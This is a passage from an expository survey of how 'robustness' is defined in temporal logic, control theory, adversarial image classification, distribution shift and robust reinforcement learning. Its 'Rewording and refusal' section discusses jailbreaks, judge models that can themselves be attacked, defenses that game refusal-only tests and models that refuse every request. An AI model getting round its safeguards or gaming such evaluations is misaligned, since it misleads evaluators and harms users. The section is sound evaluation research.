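Whether a program is continuous depends on the choice of input and output. A small change in the length of a road can completely alter the shortest route between two towns, but the length of the shortest route changes only slightly. In the knapsack problem, a program selects the most valuable set of items that fits within a budget. Small changes in the items' values have a small effect on the total value. But if an item that just fitted becomes a cent more expensive, the program has to leave it out, and the total can drop sharply. The program is correct both before and after the price change, so a program can be correct on every input and still not be robust to noise.

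Continuity alone permits large errors, because *δ* can be as small as necessary. A program that computes *eˣ* is continuous, but at *x* = 20, an input error of 0.01 changes the output by almost five million. *Proving Programs Robust* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues, 2011) therefore requires Lipschitz continuity, which means that an input change of *ε* alters the output by at most *Kε*, where *K* may depend on the size of the input but not its value. Researchers now try to prove similar bounds for neural networks. The 2012 paper accepts both definitions, so the program for *eˣ* is robust if robustness means continuity, but not if it means Lipschitz continuity.

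In these papers the program stays fixed while its input changes. *A Categorical Basis for Robust Program Analysis* (Kincaid and Zhu, 2026) instead examines how the results of an automatic program analysis change when somebody edits the program. Users of verification software complain of "butterfly effects", in which a minor edit to one part of a program changes the verification results for unrelated parts. The makers of Coverity, a commercial analyzer, avoided randomization and time limits to keep its bug reports stable. Here the target is the analysis result, and the perturbation is a change to the code. A program might behave just as well after an edit even though the verification software can no longer prove it.

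### Distance from a violation

Temporal logic lets engineers write requirements about behavior over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A run of a system, such as a day's temperature record, either satisfies a formula or violates it. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, objected that this yes-or-no result discards important information. They showed two signals that both met the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units", but one met it so narrowly that a little noise made it fail.

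They defined the robustness of a run as its distance from the nearest run that violates the formula. The distance between two runs is the largest difference between them at any moment. Calculating this directly is usually impractical, so they gave rules for a score that is easier to compute:

- "The value is below a limit" scores the limit minus the value.
- "Not" reverses the sign of a score.
- "And" takes the minimum of two scores, and "or" takes the maximum.
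- "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

Suppose a cold store must always stay below 10 °C, and four hourly readings are 6, 8.5, 7.5 and 7 °C. Each reading is scored by how many degrees it is below the limit, which gives 4, 1.5, 2.5 and 3. The run's robustness is the lowest score, 1.5. Any other run whose readings each differ from these by less than 1.5 °C also meets the requirement. If the peak had been 11 °C, the robustness would have been −1, with the negative sign indicating a violation.

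A second requirement might be that the temperature falls below 7 °C at some point. The scores are 1, −1.5, −0.5 and 0, and the requirement's score is the maximum, 1. The score for both requirements together is the smaller of 1.5 and 1, which is 1.

The score these rules give is never larger than the true distance from a violation, but it can be smaller when the formula contains "or". Suppose a value must lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1, and it is currently 0. Together the ranges allow anything from −2 to 2, so the true distance is 2. But each range alone gives a score of 1, and "or" takes the larger of the two scores, so the result is also 1. The score is exact for a run that satisfies a formula built only from basic conditions, "and" and "always".

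Hourly readings can also miss a peak. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which the readings are still sufficient. For a requirement like the 10 °C limit, the score must be larger than the most the temperature could drift from one reading before the next is taken.

Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, added measures of robustness in time. If a store has three hours to cool down and needs only two, it has an hour to spare, however close its temperature is to the limit. They also calculated how sensitive the scores are to the system's parameters.

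A score describes one run, but a control engineer wants to know about all the runs that might occur. Fainekos and Pappas show that if disturbances can move a run by at most *δ*, and its score is greater than *δ*, every disturbed run satisfies the formula too. Using this result requires finding *δ*. In a loop as fragile as Doyle's counterexample, a tiny modeling error can mean that there is no finite bound *δ*, even if the run without the error has a high score.

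### A cold store that passes two tests out of three

The three formal definitions can rank the same systems differently. Suppose the cold store's specification assumes that the door is never left open for more than ten minutes. A smooth controller, which adjusts the compressor's power gradually, keeps the store at or below 8.5 °C on a normal day, but switches the compressor off permanently if the door stays open too long. A simple thermostat, which turns the compressor fully on or off, lets the store reach 9.5 °C on a normal day, but after a long door opening the temperature recovers after three readings above the limit.

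| | Smooth controller | On/off thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from violation on a normal day | 1.5 °C | 0.5 °C |
| Is the power continuous in the temperature reading? | Yes | No |
| Readings above the limit after one long door opening | Unlimited | 3 |

The smooth controller does better on both the temporal logic score and continuity, but it will eventually spoil the food. These measures would reveal the danger only if someone extended the continuity analysis to how the power depends on how long the door is open, or scored the guarantee on a day when the door stays open for a long time.

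Scoring the entire specification can hide a failure when the assumption doesn't hold. Suppose a cold store's specification assumes that the outside temperature always stays below 35 °C and guarantees that the inside temperature stays below 10 °C. Logicians treat "if *A*, then *G*" as "not *A*, or *G*", so its score is the larger of −(score of *A*) and the score of *G*. On a normal day, with peaks of 30 °C outside and 8.5 °C inside, the score is the larger of −5 and 1.5, which is 1.5. On a day with peaks of 45 °C outside and 14 °C inside, the food spoils, but the score is the larger of 10 and −4, which is 10. Even hotter weather would raise it further. The calculation is right, because the outside temperature would have to fall by 10 °C before the specification applied again, but it doesn't measure anything the store's owner cares about.

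*A Science of CPS Robustness*, a presentation on software that controls physical equipment, proposes changing temporal logic itself to have five truth values, true and four degrees of false. Under this robust version, "if *A*, then *G*" requires that a small violation of the assumption lead to only a small violation of the guarantee. This makes Bloem's idea of proportion part of the formula's meaning.

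Continuity and robust synthesis can also conflict in principle. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues describe a specification under which the output must stay on forever if the first input is on, and off forever if it is off. Changing one input then changes every output, so no correct system can be continuous in any useful sense. A correct system still counts as robust by their definition, because the specification contains no assumption that the environment could break and the system never makes an error. Chaudhuri's basic definition, in turn, makes every program whose inputs can only be true or false continuous, because the only arbitrarily small change to such an input is no change at all. That test could therefore never detect a sulk state in an arbiter. *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers* (2014) extended the stricter, proportional definition to machines that turn one sequence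 of symbols into another, but this requires choosing a measure of distance between sequences.

Some researchers have tried to separate the terms. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) calls the temporal logic score a "satisfaction value" and uses "robustness" only for how well a system copes with deviations from its expected behavior. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still uses the older definition, based on the minimum and maximum rules, so "robust synthesis" now has two meanings within formal methods.

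## Deep learning: altered inputs, shifted data and misuse

Formal methods researchers had asked whether a small change in a program's input could cause a large change in its output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that this can happen in image classifiers. They took pictures that a network labeled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They found one for every picture they tried, in every network they studied, and a person could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Spammers had long disguised messages to get past learned filters, but Szegedy and colleagues had expected good image classifiers to ignore changes that people can't see.

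Robustness in deep learning can mean resistance to such changes or to distribution shift. It can now also mean that a language model answers reworded questions consistently or refuses harmful requests.

### Why invisible changes work

Let *x* be a picture, written as a list of brightness values between 0 and 1, and let *f*(*x*) be the label that the network gives it. To get a different label *l*, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change *r* that

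minimizes ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every value of *x* + *r* between 0 and 1.

Here ‖*r*‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared values. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss, which measures how far the network is from answering *l*. For AlexNet, a leading classifier at the time, the average change over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 per value, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

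The gap between deliberate and random changes that Zhang and colleagues measured was already large in 2013. On handwritten digits, one network misclassified every adversarial example after changes of about 0.06 per value. Random noise 16 times as strong left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still labelled about half of them correctly. Adversarial examples made for one digit classifier also caused a 20% error rate in another with smaller layers, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors. An attacker can therefore prepare examples on one network and use them against another.

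Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy pockets of inputs that random sampling seldom hits. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) instead argued that these examples arise because much of a network's arithmetic is linear. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a typical color photograph. If each value moves slightly up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, but an attacker who knows the weights can choose each direction so that the effects add up. If all the weights are the same size, the attacker moves the sum about 390 times as far as random noise typically does. In the heated room, by comparison, an opponent who controlled the draughts could push the temperature less than twice as far as random draughts did.

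### Training against an opponent

Adversarial examples led to the definition of local robustness given earlier. With *ε* as the chosen distance, it requires that, for every input *x*′,

‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ *ε* implies *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*).

The tolerance is zero because the label must not change at all. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that the choice of *ε* can make the result meaningless. If *ε* is too small, the test hardly challenges the network, and if it is too large, the altered picture may really show something else.

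Robustness also depends on how the size of a change is measured. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, has two common perturbation sets. One lets every value change by up to 8/255, and the other limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.5. Each picture has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, well over the second limit. But the second set allows a single value to change by 0.5, about 16 times as much as the first allows. Neither set contains the other, so robustness to one doesn't imply robustness to the other.

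Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the definition into an objective for training:

min over *θ* of E[max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)]

- *θ* stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- *x* is an input and *y* is its correct label.
- *S* is the perturbation set, and *δ* is one change from it.
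- *L* is the loss, which is high when the network favors a wrong label.
- E is the average over the inputs that the network might receive.

For each input, an imaginary attacker picks the change that maximizes the loss. The developer then looks for the parameters that minimize the average of these losses.

Mądry and colleagues traced such objectives back to the statistician Abraham Wald, and this one resembles Huber's game against nature. But Huber's opponent had to choose a single distribution before anyone drew the sample, whereas this attacker can inspect the network and choose a different change for every picture. The objective also takes the worst case over changes but the average over pictures, so a network with 75% robust accuracy can fail on a quarter of the pictures.

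In adversarial training, an algorithm approximates the attacker by taking several small steps that each raise the loss. If a step leaves the perturbation set, the algorithm returns to the nearest permitted change. The developer then trains the network to label the altered picture correctly. The algorithm might stop at a minor peak of the loss and miss a much worse change. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several pictures. The peaks it found were far apart but nearly equal in height. The researchers conjectured that no attack based on gradients, the slopes of the loss, would do much better, but they couldn't rule out isolated higher peaks.

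In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2017) concluded that secure networks were within reach. Their best network labeled 46% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under the strongest attack they tried. Many later defenses turned out to be weaker than their inventors reported, because the original tests had missed successful attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) therefore set up *RobustBench*, a leaderboard that tests every network against the same collection of attacks.

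*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest score there is now 75.28%. The network with that score labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%. Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and found that networks robust to changes of 8/255 were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average difference was 17.5 points.

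These figures matter even to people who expect no attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that a network can outperform people on ordinary pictures but do worse than the most uninformed person on pictures an adversary has altered. This suggests that people and networks make decisions in fundamentally different ways, a difference that accuracy on ordinary pictures does not reveal.

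### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that no change in the perturbation set alters a network's label. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on an annual contest between programs that search for such proofs. Each problem specifies a network, a set of allowed inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The program returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

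A basic method tracks a range of inputs through the network. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units each copy it, and the output is the difference between the two copies. The true output is always 0, but if the program records only the range of each copy, it can only bound the output between −0.2 and 0.2. This isn't enough to prove that the output stays below 0.15. If the program then splits the input range at 0.5 and checks each half separately, the bound in each half is at most 0.1, which proves the requirement for the whole range.

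The best programs in 2026 combined splitting with bounds that preserve some of the relationships between units, but they can still run out of time. Pairing each of six networks trained specifically to be provable with each test picture produced 60,000 problems. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, the winning program left 2,994 undecided, including 14% of the problems for one network.

Another approach relies on Lipschitz continuity, which Chaudhuri and colleagues required of programs. Suppose a network's score is positive for one class and negative for the other, and a change of length *r* can alter the score by at most *Kr*. Then no change smaller than |score|/*K* can alter the label. Multiplying the *K* of each layer gives a valid *K* for the network, but it is often far too large. Thirty layers with a *K* of 1.1 each give 17.4, even if the network never amplifies a change that much.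 Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this growth by building networks from operations that each have a *K* of 1. Their largest network has two billion parameters, compared with at most 86 million in the earlier networks of this kind that they list for the same large photographs.

Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture and lets the network vote on the label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the distance within which the winning label is safe as

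*r* = (*σ*/2)[*Φ*⁻¹(*p*₁) − *Φ*⁻¹(*p*₂)].

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ is a lower limit on the winner's share of the vote, and *p*₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's. The function *Φ*⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If *σ* is 0.5, *p*₁ is 90% and *p*₂ is 10%, the safe distance is 0.64. This guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network's answer to a single picture. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because a finite number of votes can only estimate the shares. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number of noisy copies at tens or hundreds of thousands per input.

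Recent CIFAR-10 results from Bunzel, Ladner and colleagues and Hu and colleagues show how much the score depends on the kind of evidence and the perturbation set. The first row comes from attacks and the others from proofs.

| Evidence | Changes covered | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks | Each value by up to 8/255 | 93.6% | At most 75.3% |
| Bounds and splitting | Each value by up to 8/255 | 57.2% | At least 35.5% |
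| Bounds and splitting | Each value by up to 2/255 | 83.5% | At least 66.0% |
| Lipschitz limit | Euclidean length up to 36/255 | 92.7% | At least 81.7% |
| Lipschitz limit | Euclidean length up to 108/255 | 92.7% | At least 55.8% |

The top two rows cover the same changes, but the score from attacks is more than twice the score from proofs. Part of the difference may come from attacks that nobody has found yet, and part from the accuracy that developers give up to make a network's robustness provable. The 81.7% in the fourth row covers a very small set of changes. If an attacker spreads a change of length 36/255 evenly over the picture, each value moves by 0.65/255, less than one brightness step.

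Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security, because a network's label can be stable and still wrong. If an attacker has already altered a picture, a certificate can guarantee the stability of the wrong label. Benchmarks exclude such cases by counting only pictures whose labels are known to be correct, but a deployed system has no correct label to check against.

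The proof can be unreliable. In the main part of the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. An input very close to the boundary between two labels can therefore get different results on different machines. The organizers eventually want programs to produce proofs that others can check.

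Some problems in the contest have a different target. In one, the task is to determine whether a drone remains stable when a neural network controls it. A second network, trained to approximate the equations of flight, represents the drone's motion, so a proof covers that approximation and not necessarily the real drone. Control engineers faced the same gap between nominal model and plant.

### Fog, sketches and new photographs

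A network can fail because of changes nobody designed, such as blur from fog or an out-of-focus camera. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a test for common changes like these, based on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The resulting test, ImageNet-C, applies 75 computer-generated corruptions, including different strengths of noise, blur, simulated weather and image compression (*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

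Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in relative robustness to corruption between AlexNet and the later ResNet family. They also found that a defense against adversarial examples still gave substantial protection against common image changes, such as those caused by bad weather, even though attackers had already bypassed it. Later critics objected that their benchmark underestimates robustness in many applications because it treats every corruption as new, even if the system has encountered it many times.

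ImageNet-C consists of computer-altered photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether success on such synthetic changes predicts success on unmodified pictures from new sources. They evaluated 204 networks under 213 conditions. The natural tests included video frames, objects in unusual scenes, and ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected by the original ImageNet procedure. People had reviewed the labels, and in an earlier experiment human accuracy was about the same on ImageNetV2 as on the original test.

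Their main concern was to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one network scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted test, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second network does better on both tests but loses 14 points instead of five. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve *β* to the scores of 78 ordinary networks to predict shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. They then defined effective robustness as

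*ρ* = accuracy on the shifted test − *β*(accuracy on the standard test).

If the curve predicts 70% for the first network and 80% for the second, their effective robustness is +5 and −4 points. A training method could raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both tests, so Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, the change in a network's accuracy on the shifted data when a developer applies the method to it.

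Robustness gains on synthetic changes seldom carried over to new datasets. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as blur, was a better predictor than the average, but training on those corruptions didn't produce substantial effective robustness on new datasets.

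The result has exceptions. On one set of video frames, tested using the worst frame from each short run of similar ones, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But their ordinary accuracy was so much lower that, in networks of one common design, adversarial training reduced accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points. On a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, one adversarially trained network gained 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 points of relative robustness.

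Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. The benefit was inconsistent, and one network trained on about 300 times as much data as usual had slightly negative effective robustness.

Since 2020, training on enormous web datasets has become common, which makes older tests harder to interpret. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION, a web dataset with hundreds of millions of images. Blur is a distribution shift for a network trained on clean photographs, but not for one trained on plenty of blurred ones. Strong networks now score so similarly on ImageNet-C that it barely distinguishes between them.

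Li and colleagues designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles that each show something else. They tested 58 vision models and collected 11,400 answers from 19 people. The best models matched or outperformed the best people, whereas people had outperformed models in earlier work. This is substantial progress on images unlikely to appear on the web, but the distortions are synthetic, so the results don't show whether the models cope equally well with natural shifts.

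General accuracy also remains a confounding factor. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which changes pictures gradually, such as toward a cartoon style, finds larger models more robust but attributes part of the effect to their higher accuracy on ordinary pictures. Taori and colleagues introduced the term "effective robustness" to deal with this problem, but the term now has a second meaning. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy, and notes that this differs from the earlier definition. Suppose two ordinary networks lie exactly on the curve, and one falls from 60% to 48% while the other falls from 90% to 81%. Both have an effective robustness of zero by the older definition, but 80% and 90% by the newer one.

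### Rewording and refusal

People often call a language model robust if it gives the same answer when a user rewords a question. This resembles the definition for pictures, but text has no equally convenient measure of distance. Adding the single word "not" can reverse a question's meaning, while rewriting the whole question can preserve it. The natural perturbation set would be every wording with the same meaning, but no simple rule defines that set.

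Researchers can instead test particular substitutions or misspellings, but then the result depends on which ones they choose. Taori and colleagues cite work by Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk that found limited transfer between robustness to synthetic word substitutions and robustness to natural ones, much as with images. It is also unclear how much a model's output should be allowed to change. Two explanations can agree without sharing a sentence, and someone who asks twice for a poem may want two different poems. A classifier's labels avoid this difficulty, which is one reason methods such as randomized smoothing began with classification.

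Robustness can also mean that a model refuses harmful requests even when someone tries to get around its safeguards. Researchers call a successful attempt a jailbreak. Robustness in this sense is a requirement on every output, and consistency alone does not meet it, because a model that always helped with harmful requests would also be consistent.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than they were for image classifiers. An attacker who alters an image must keep the change small, because if a cat is replaced with a dog, the label "dog" is correct. A harmful answer is undesirable whatever the input was, so limiting how far the input can differ from some original request would serve little purpose. Researchers therefore usually let attackers use any text.

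Researchers still disagree about what should count as an attack. If a user supplies harmful text and the model merely repeats it, this is little evidence about the model's safeguards. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it. That would make attacking an image classifier trivial, because the attacker could train it to give wrong labels. In research on refusal, it can be a realistic concern, since people can modify a model whose parameters are public. Two models described as robust to misuse may therefore have been tested against attackers with very different powers.

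An attack's success is also hard to measure. Harmful answers are harder to recognize than wrong labels because "harmful" has no formal definition, and people without specialist knowledge struggle to judge whether dangerous instructions would work. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues note that many such tests count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if its content is harmless. The judging model can also be vulnerable to attack. A defense that filters answers much as the judging model does can score almost perfectly without stopping the attacks that the judging model fails to detect.

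A model that refuses every request passes a test that checks only for refusals, just as an arbiter that never grants access can satisfy a badly written specification. Evaluators must therefore also measure usefulness. For an image classifier, they can measure accuracy on unaltered pictures. Usefulness is harder to measure for a language model, because it has no fixed list of tasks and its users need different things from it.

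Searching for the worst case is also less reliable for text than for images. An algorithm can change pixel values by tiny amounts and follow the slope of the loss toward a failure, but words change in jumps, and the number of possible texts is practically unlimited. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. An automated test that finds no failure is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Many companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

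Rando and colleagues acknowledge that solving the older problem, resistance to small pixel changes, was necessary but not sufficient for security. That problem remains largely unsolved, but it let everyone attempt the same task and compare results. Researchers could recover part of that advantage by choosing a target that a program can check, such as never revealing a particular password. A failure would then be almost as easy to recognize as a wrong label, although the attacker could still type anything.

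## Two problems in which the definitions conflicted

Different definitions of robustness do little harm while each field works on its own problems. They conflicted when reinforcement learning researchers began to train machine controllers, which control engineers had long designed from equations. They conflicted again when statisticians and optimization researchers both gave advice on making decisions from imperfect data. In each case, a method that was robust by one field's definition could fail by the other's.

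### Modeling errors as an opponent

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives rewards. It learns from these a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Developers often train robots in a simulator because trial and error on a real robot is slow and can be dangerous. But a simulator is a nominal model, and a policy that works in it can fail on a real floor that has more friction than the simulated one.

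Morimoto and Doya (2000), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed a remedy from H-infinity control, which treats a modeling error as a disturbance that an opponent chooses. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* credits them with introducing the term "robust reinforcement learning". In their method, an actor chooses the control signal *u*, a disturber chooses the disturbance *w*, and a critic estimates how good each state is in the long run. The actor tries to maximize the total over time of

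*r*(*x*, *u*) + *γ*²*w*²,

and the disturber tries to minimize it. Here *r* is the ordinary reward in state *x*, and later amounts count for less than earlier ones. The second term makes force costly for the disturber, so it pays to push only where a push does enough damage. If *γ* is too small, force is so cheap that no suitable policy exists.

Morimoto and Doya tested the method on a simulated pendulum. Near the upright position, where linear equations describe the motion well, the learned controller was close to the exact H-infinity solution. They then trained a robust controller and an ordinary one to swing up a 1 kg pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01. The ordinary controller needed fewer swings, but when they raised the mass to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, only the robust controller could still swing the pendulum up.

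Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, addressed a different kind of modeling error. In a Markov decision process, each action leads to one of several states with certain probabilities. Analysts usually estimate these probabilities from past data and then treat the estimates as exact, although small errors can make the resulting policy much worse. Iyengar replaced each estimate with a set *P*(*s*, *a*) of plausible probabilities for taking action *a* in state *s*. The value of a state is then

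*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of min over *p* in *P*(*s*, *a*) of E[*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *V*′(*s*′)],

where *s*′ is the next state, *V*′ is its value one step later, and E is the average under the probabilities *p*. Researchers now call this a robust Markov decision process.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route or a long one. From a few observations, its owner estimates that the short route is clear on 90% of days, but the true figure could be as low as 60%. From many more observations, the owner estimates that the long route is clear on 80% of days, and the true figure is at least 75%. An ordinary planner picks the short route because its estimate is higher, while a robust planner picks the long one because its worst case is better.

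The equation requires an assumption that Iyengar calls rectangularity: the opponent's choice of probabilities at one step doesn't restrict its later choices. This can make the worst case too pessimistic. Suppose a farmer needs a dry day for sowing and then a day of rain, and the chance of a dry day is the same on both days, somewhere between 70% and 90%. The farmer's worst chance of success is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Under rectangularity, the opponent can choose 70% for the first day and 90% for the second, which lowers the worst chance to 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. But rectangularity keeps the computation manageable. If the sets are confidence regions (ranges of probabilities that fit the data at a chosen level of confidence), solving the robust problem takes only modestly more work than solving the ordinary one.

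Both methods come with a worst-case claim, but they measure success by reward. Iyengar's equation has no term for loop stability, which is the control engineer's target.

### Training a robot against an adversary

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues extended Morimoto and Doya's idea to deep neural networks. They argued that nobody can list every way a simulator might differ from the world, but that many differences act like extra forces. High friction, for example, resembles a force against the direction of motion. They therefore trained a second network, the adversary, to apply forces at chosen points on a simulated robot, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. The adversary's reward was the agent's with the sign reversed.

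Both networks start with random parameters. The algorithm trains the agent for a while with the adversary fixed, then trains the adversary with the agent fixed, and repeats. A limit on the adversary's force determines how severe the training is. Pinto and colleagues warned that a very high limit makes learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from doing its task.

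The adversary learned sensible tactics. When a pole on a stationary cart was already leaning, it pushed the pole further over. When the hopper was on the ground, the adversary pushed upward to reduce the foot's grip.

The researchers trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, then tested them with masses and friction coefficients not used in training. For most combinations, adversarial training led to higher rewards than ordinary training. It also helped on some tasks when the test conditions matched those in training. The best policy's reward rose from 5,093 to 5,444 for a running robot and from 5,418 to 5,854 for a walking one, but fell very slightly for the hopper and a swimming robot.

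These results are good under a definition of robustness based on reward, but they cover only the masses and friction values tested. Training against one adversary also does not prove that the agent can withstand every force within the limit.

### A stable loop that training made unstable

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, examined the alternating scheme on linear-quadratic problems, for which control theory already provides exact answers. In their main example, a single quantity *x* should stay at zero. The controller responds to an error with gain *k*, the opponent responds with gain *h*, and at each step the error is multiplied by

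2.7 − 0.45*k* + 0.15*h*.

Without control, the error grows 2.7-fold at each step. Each step adds *x*² + *u*² − 2.07*w*² to a total that the controller tries to minimize and the opponent tries to maximize. Here *u* = *kx* is the controller's effort (the paper gives *k* the opposite sign), and *w*, which has size |*hx*|, is the opponent's. The opponent's effort is subtracted from the total, so it counts against the opponent. At the equilibrium, *k* is 5.50 and *h* is 0.88, and each error is 36% of the one before.

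If training starts with *k* = 4.6 and no opponent, each error is 63% of the one before, so the loop is stable. The algorithm then holds *k* fixed and improves the opponent. For a starting error of 1, the total cost is 37 when *h* is 0, 103 when *h* is 2, and 513 when *h* is 2.4. The cost grows without limit as *h* approaches 2.47, where errors stop shrinking. Since the opponent can always raise the cost by moving *h* closer to 2.47, training makes the loop unstable.

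Zhang and colleagues concluded that the starting controller has to be robustly stabilizing, not just stabilizing. In this setting, that means a certain H-infinity norm must be below 1. Starting from zero error, the opponent's penalty for any disturbance is then larger than the damage the disturbance does. The norm is 1.33 for *k* = 4.6 and 0.75 for *k* = 5.50. Any *k* between 3.78 and 8.22 stabilizes the loop when there is no opponent, but only values between about 4.95 and 6.66 are robustly stabilizing.

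Even from a robustly stabilizing start, the algorithm can fail if it trains each side for too long before switching. With *k* = 6.6, the loop overshoots slightly, and the opponent's best reply is to make the overshoot worse, with *h* = −2.56. If the algorithm then freezes the opponent and keeps improving the controller, *k* falls steadily, which at first saves effort. Once *k* is below 3.55, the frozen opponent's effort outweighs the controller's errors and effort combined, so the total is negative. The controller can then improve its score indefinitely by letting the errors persist, which lowers the total further. By then it could no longer stabilize the system without the opponent, and near *k* = 2.92 the loop becomes unstable even with the opponent present.

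The remedy is to train the opponent fully against the current controller, change the controller by one small step, and repeat. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the first controller is robustly stabilizing and the steps are small enough, every later controller is also robustly stabilizing and the sequence converges to the equilibrium. To find a suitable first controller, they take any stabilizing controller and adjust it in whichever direction lowers the H-infinity norm, until the norm is below 1. When they started from a controller found this way for *k* = 4.6, even a simple scheme that alternated single steps of the controller and the opponent converged quickly. The adjustment requires calculating the norm or estimating it from data.

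### What a control engineer would have required

Before comparing rewards, a control engineer would have required the loop to be stable for every disturbance in a stated set, and throughout training if that took place on a real machine. Pinto and colleagues measured reward after training and started from random parameters, which do not guarantee stability. Morimoto and Doya started their linear test from a controller designed to be stable, but the example with *k* = 4.6 shows that this precaution is not always enough.

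The definitions of robust reinforcement learning collected in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* refer to disturbances, modeling errors, and the sensitivity of a policy to uncertain probabilities, but none mentions stability. When Pinto and colleagues reported that their method improved training stability, they meant that results were more consistent across random starts. A method could improve stability in that sense and still produce a loop in which errors grow.

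The linear-quadratic analysis doesn't show that Pinto's robots were unstable. The adversary they trained against had a fixed limit on its force, whereas the opponent in the analysis can push harder as the error grows. Their trials also ended after a set time, so the total reward was always finite, and a simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without damage. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the analysis, listed as a limitation that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. But Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm under favorable conditions, including exact slopes of the cost, and it still failed on a system with one variable. They expect the problem to get worse when the slopes are estimated from noisy trials. This is a good reason to check stability separately when training a real machine this way.

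Later researchers have brought the missing requirement back. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, observe that when a system is hard to stabilize, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy, and that too strong an adversary can make the policy less robust. They add a constraint intended to keep the system stable during training. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) applies the idea of robustness against unseen disturbances to a four-rotor drone.

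*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) treats the ordinary and worst-case problems as special cases of one problem, which includes both random noise and a disturbance chosen by an opponent. Setting the opponent's disturbance to zero gives the ordinary linear-quadratic problem, and setting the noise to zero gives the worst-case, or H-infinity, problem.

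### A depot on a long road

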